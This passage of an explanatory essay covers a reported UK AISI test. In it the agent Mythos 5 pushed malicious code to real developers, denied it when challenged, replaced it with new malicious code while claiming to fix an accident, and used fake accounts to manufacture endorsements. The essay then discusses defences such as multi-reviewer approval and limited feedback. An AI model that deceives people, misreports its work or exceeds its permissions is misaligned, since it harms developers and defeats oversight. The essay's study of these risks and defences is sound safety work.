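When a GitHub user publicly called the code malicious, the agent denied it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent then replaced the code with a new malicious version while claiming to have fixed an accident. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, adds that the agent timed further fake endorsements to look like independent opinions. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

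Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, so the incident shows that an AI can turn to false identities and social pressure on its own when they seem useful for its task. If the attempt had succeeded, it would have been deception rather than takeover, because the maintainer would have approved the code believing it was good for the project.

We can learn very little from one refusal about how often such attempts would succeed, because even a trick that works nine times out of ten fails once in ten. To be 95% confident that the success rate was below 1%, we would need about 300 independent failures and no successes. Even at a rate of 1%, an attacker would succeed about ten times across a thousand similar projects. AISI thought that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because it depended on human vigilance instead of a reliable technical barrier.

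The incident is also weak evidence that AI systems seek power. The agent was trying to solve an exercise, and some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, though it behaved the same way in some runs where it had what it needed. It is unclear whether the agent knew that its targets were real. iTnews quotes its reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it apparently still decided that the developers were part of the test.

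Experts interpreted the incident differently. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and worries more about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more concerned that models from several companies have taken unauthorised routes to their goals, even though the companies have strong incentives to prevent this. Both concerns can be justified, because an agent that is only pursuing its task can still deceive people who might obstruct it.

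The maintainer could also inspect the code before accepting it, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. Many targets of persuasion, such as a minister deciding whether to trust an AI's advice on a treaty, have no equivalent test.

### Limits on exposure

Sean Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that cybersecurity specialists responded to the incident by warning against approval processes that rely on one person's judgement. People can limit a persuader's influence by involving several people in a decision, replacing video with text, spending less time with the source, or giving it less feedback.

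Replacing video with plain text weakens the premise that the senses carry a large amount of information, because text has a tiny fraction of video's bandwidth as long as the reader's own software draws the letters. This would block flashing lights, altered photographs and anything like the sky in "Trojan Sky", but the sender could still use arguments, lies, flattery, threats and bribes. Mythos 5 approached the maintainer using only text and code. Text may make some deception easier, because the reader cannot see or hear who is writing.

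Spending less time with a source mainly weakens the premise that its effect would last. In the simple model of recovery, halving daily exposure halves the level at which a shift in behaviour settles. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay stopped using the internet where he slept and ate, and used it instead at a place a ten-minute commute away. But limiting time does little to protect against a request that has to succeed only once, such as a request to approve a piece of code.

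Less feedback makes it harder for an optimiser to find a stimulus that works. A company could ask an AI for a written report, discuss it in private and tell the AI only whether the proposal was accepted. If the AI learned one yes-or-no decision a week, it would need at least ten weeks to work out which of 1,000 equally likely types of person it was dealing with. Limiting feedback would not stop a message that works on most people, or one that the AI had already refined on others. The company would also be unable to question the AI, and questioning is often how people discover that an argument is bad.

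Requiring several people to agree weakens the premise that a suitable input exists, because the same proposal has to persuade different people. If a false claim fools each of three reviewers 10% of the time and they judge independently, it will fool all three once in a thousand attempts. If approval needs only a majority, the rate rises to 2.8%. The protection is weaker when the reviewers are prone to the same mistakes, or when later reviewers know what earlier ones decided and feel pressure to agree. Someone also has to check that the reviewers are real, since Mythos 5 tried to manufacture agreement with fake accounts. Even real, independent reviewers can all accept a bad argument if it is persuasive enough.

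Adding people helps only when an action needs everyone's agreement. If any one of five employees could leak a model's weights and an attacker had a 10% chance of persuading each, the chance of persuading at least one would be 41%. It is then safer to give fewer people access, or to require two of them to act together.

These measures would do less against the gradual change that Kokotajlo describes, because people would willingly use the tools to strengthen their own beliefs. Limiting exposure too broadly could make that problem worse, because isolation tends to strengthen commitment, as it seems to have done among recruits to the Unification Church. People who listen only to their own side to avoid manipulation also lose contact with those most likely to tell them that their side is wrong.
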